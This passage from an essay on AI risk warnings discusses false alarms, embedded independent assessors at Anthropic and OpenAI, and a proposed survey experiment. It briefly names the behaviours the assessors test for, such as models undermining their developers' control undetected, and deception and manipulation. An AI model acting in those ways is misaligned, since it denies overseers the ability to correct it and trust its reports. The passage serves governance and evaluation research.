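Follow-ups should be most useful when people have acted on the warning, because the absence of harm doesn't by itself show whether their actions prevented any. After a warning like the one about Mythos, a developer could publish how many of the reported flaws maintainers had confirmed, how many they had repaired, and how many reports were mistaken. Companies may be slow to report embarrassing results, so it would help to set the date in advance or have someone else report them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment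 of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR repeats the assessment regularly, readers will be able to compare what each company said with what happened later.

In theory, a warning is more credible when the warner loses something by giving it. In the evacuation game of Rigos and colleagues, an authority that orders an evacuation despite a large enough loss to itself shows that it has strong evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. A company that gives up progress in a race probably believes there is a problem, though outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up.

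If warning the public requires a large sacrifice, developers may also withhold warnings that people would want to hear. A developer that had to stop selling a model whenever it mentioned a 5% danger would soon stop mentioning 5% dangers, and many people already keep quiet about unlikely risks for fear of seeming alarmist. It is reasonable to expect a sacrifice from a company that says its model is too dangerous for others to have, but when a company gives an early warning about an unlikely harm, it is better to ask for good evidence.

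### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators use company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

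OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
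- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These assessors mostly check companies' claims that their models are safe, so they are better placed to prevent a miss than to identify a false alarm. In May, for example, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low.

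A second disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up the work, though less than twofold. In a confidential version, the company put its best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. A company that wanted to frighten people could easily have rounded up, so this counts against the idea that developers always exaggerate danger, though a company may have reasons to play up one danger and play down another.

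*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem* proposes that public bodies, such as America's standards institute and Britain's AI Security Institute, do their own tests when a developer claims that a model is unusually dangerous. They would screen the model within days of the claim and complete structured tests within weeks, before public opinion hardened. Software maintainers could do part of this work for claims about hacking, but testing a withheld model would still require the company's cooperation or a law.

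Readers also need to see enough evidence to judge the assessors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about which was right. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and spot evaluators who are too friendly to a company. She also thinks companies' current risk claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

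At OpenAI, the complaints are mostly about how much access assessors have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which could deter someone with a serious concern. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

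Apollo secured some useful rights in its agreement with OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. To publish something an employee said, Apollo needs its own proof or a formal statement from OpenAI, and it can say so if OpenAI refuses to give one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Readers will at least know when something is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

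Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The comparison with banks overstates the assessors' independence, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

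METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is a reason to take it more seriously when it agrees. If an assessor had never contradicted a company, a listener who suspected it of just repeating whatever the company says would still have reason to, and should give its confirmation little weight.

### A survey experiment

Researchers could measure the false-alarm effect for AI by randomly assigning about 9,600 adults to three equal groups that read different accounts of GPT-2. The first group would read how the program worked, with no mention of a warning. The second would also read the headline version of the warning and learn that the release was uneventful. The third would read the same account as the second, but with OpenAI's actual wording in place of the headline version. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of an apparent false alarm from the effect of the headlines.

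The researchers would then show everyone a developer's warning about a new model and say that the model was imaginary. Half would see "this model may be catastrophic", and half would see the version with a stated harm, a 5% chance, a two-year limit and a named judge. A random half of the readers of each version would also read that an outside assessor had examined the model and agreed with the warning. This gives twelve groups of 800.

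Participants would estimate the chance of serious harm and separately rate the developer's honesty and competence. They would also say whether they supported a particular precaution, such as a three-month delay before release. They could then spend a few minutes writing to their legislator in favour of such delays for real models. The messages would show whether a change in belief affects what people do, which survey answers can't establish.

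With 3,200 people reading each account of GPT-2, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 percentage points in support for the precaution. It would be worse at testing the remedies, because precise wording or an outside assessor would have to reduce the false-alarm effect by about seven points for the experiment to show it, and the whole effect may be smaller than that. Researchers who care mainly about remedies should use fewer groups or recruit many more people.

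Reading one article is a weak substitute for years of hearing warnings. The researchers could keep in touch with the participants and wait for a real danger claim with a deadline. When the deadline passed, they would tell a random half what had happened, and later ask everyone about the next real warning. This would test published follow-ups directly and show how many people had noticed the outcome without being told.

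If belief in the developer fell but support and messages held steady, the result would resemble what Dow and Cutter thought they had found in South Carolina. If all three fell, the result would support Breznitz's account. Neither result would reveal much about software maintainers or legislators. Researchers could study maintainers by recording how quickly they answer new flaw reports after a run of bogus ones. Legislators are too few and too busy for a large experiment, but their staff might take part in a smaller one.
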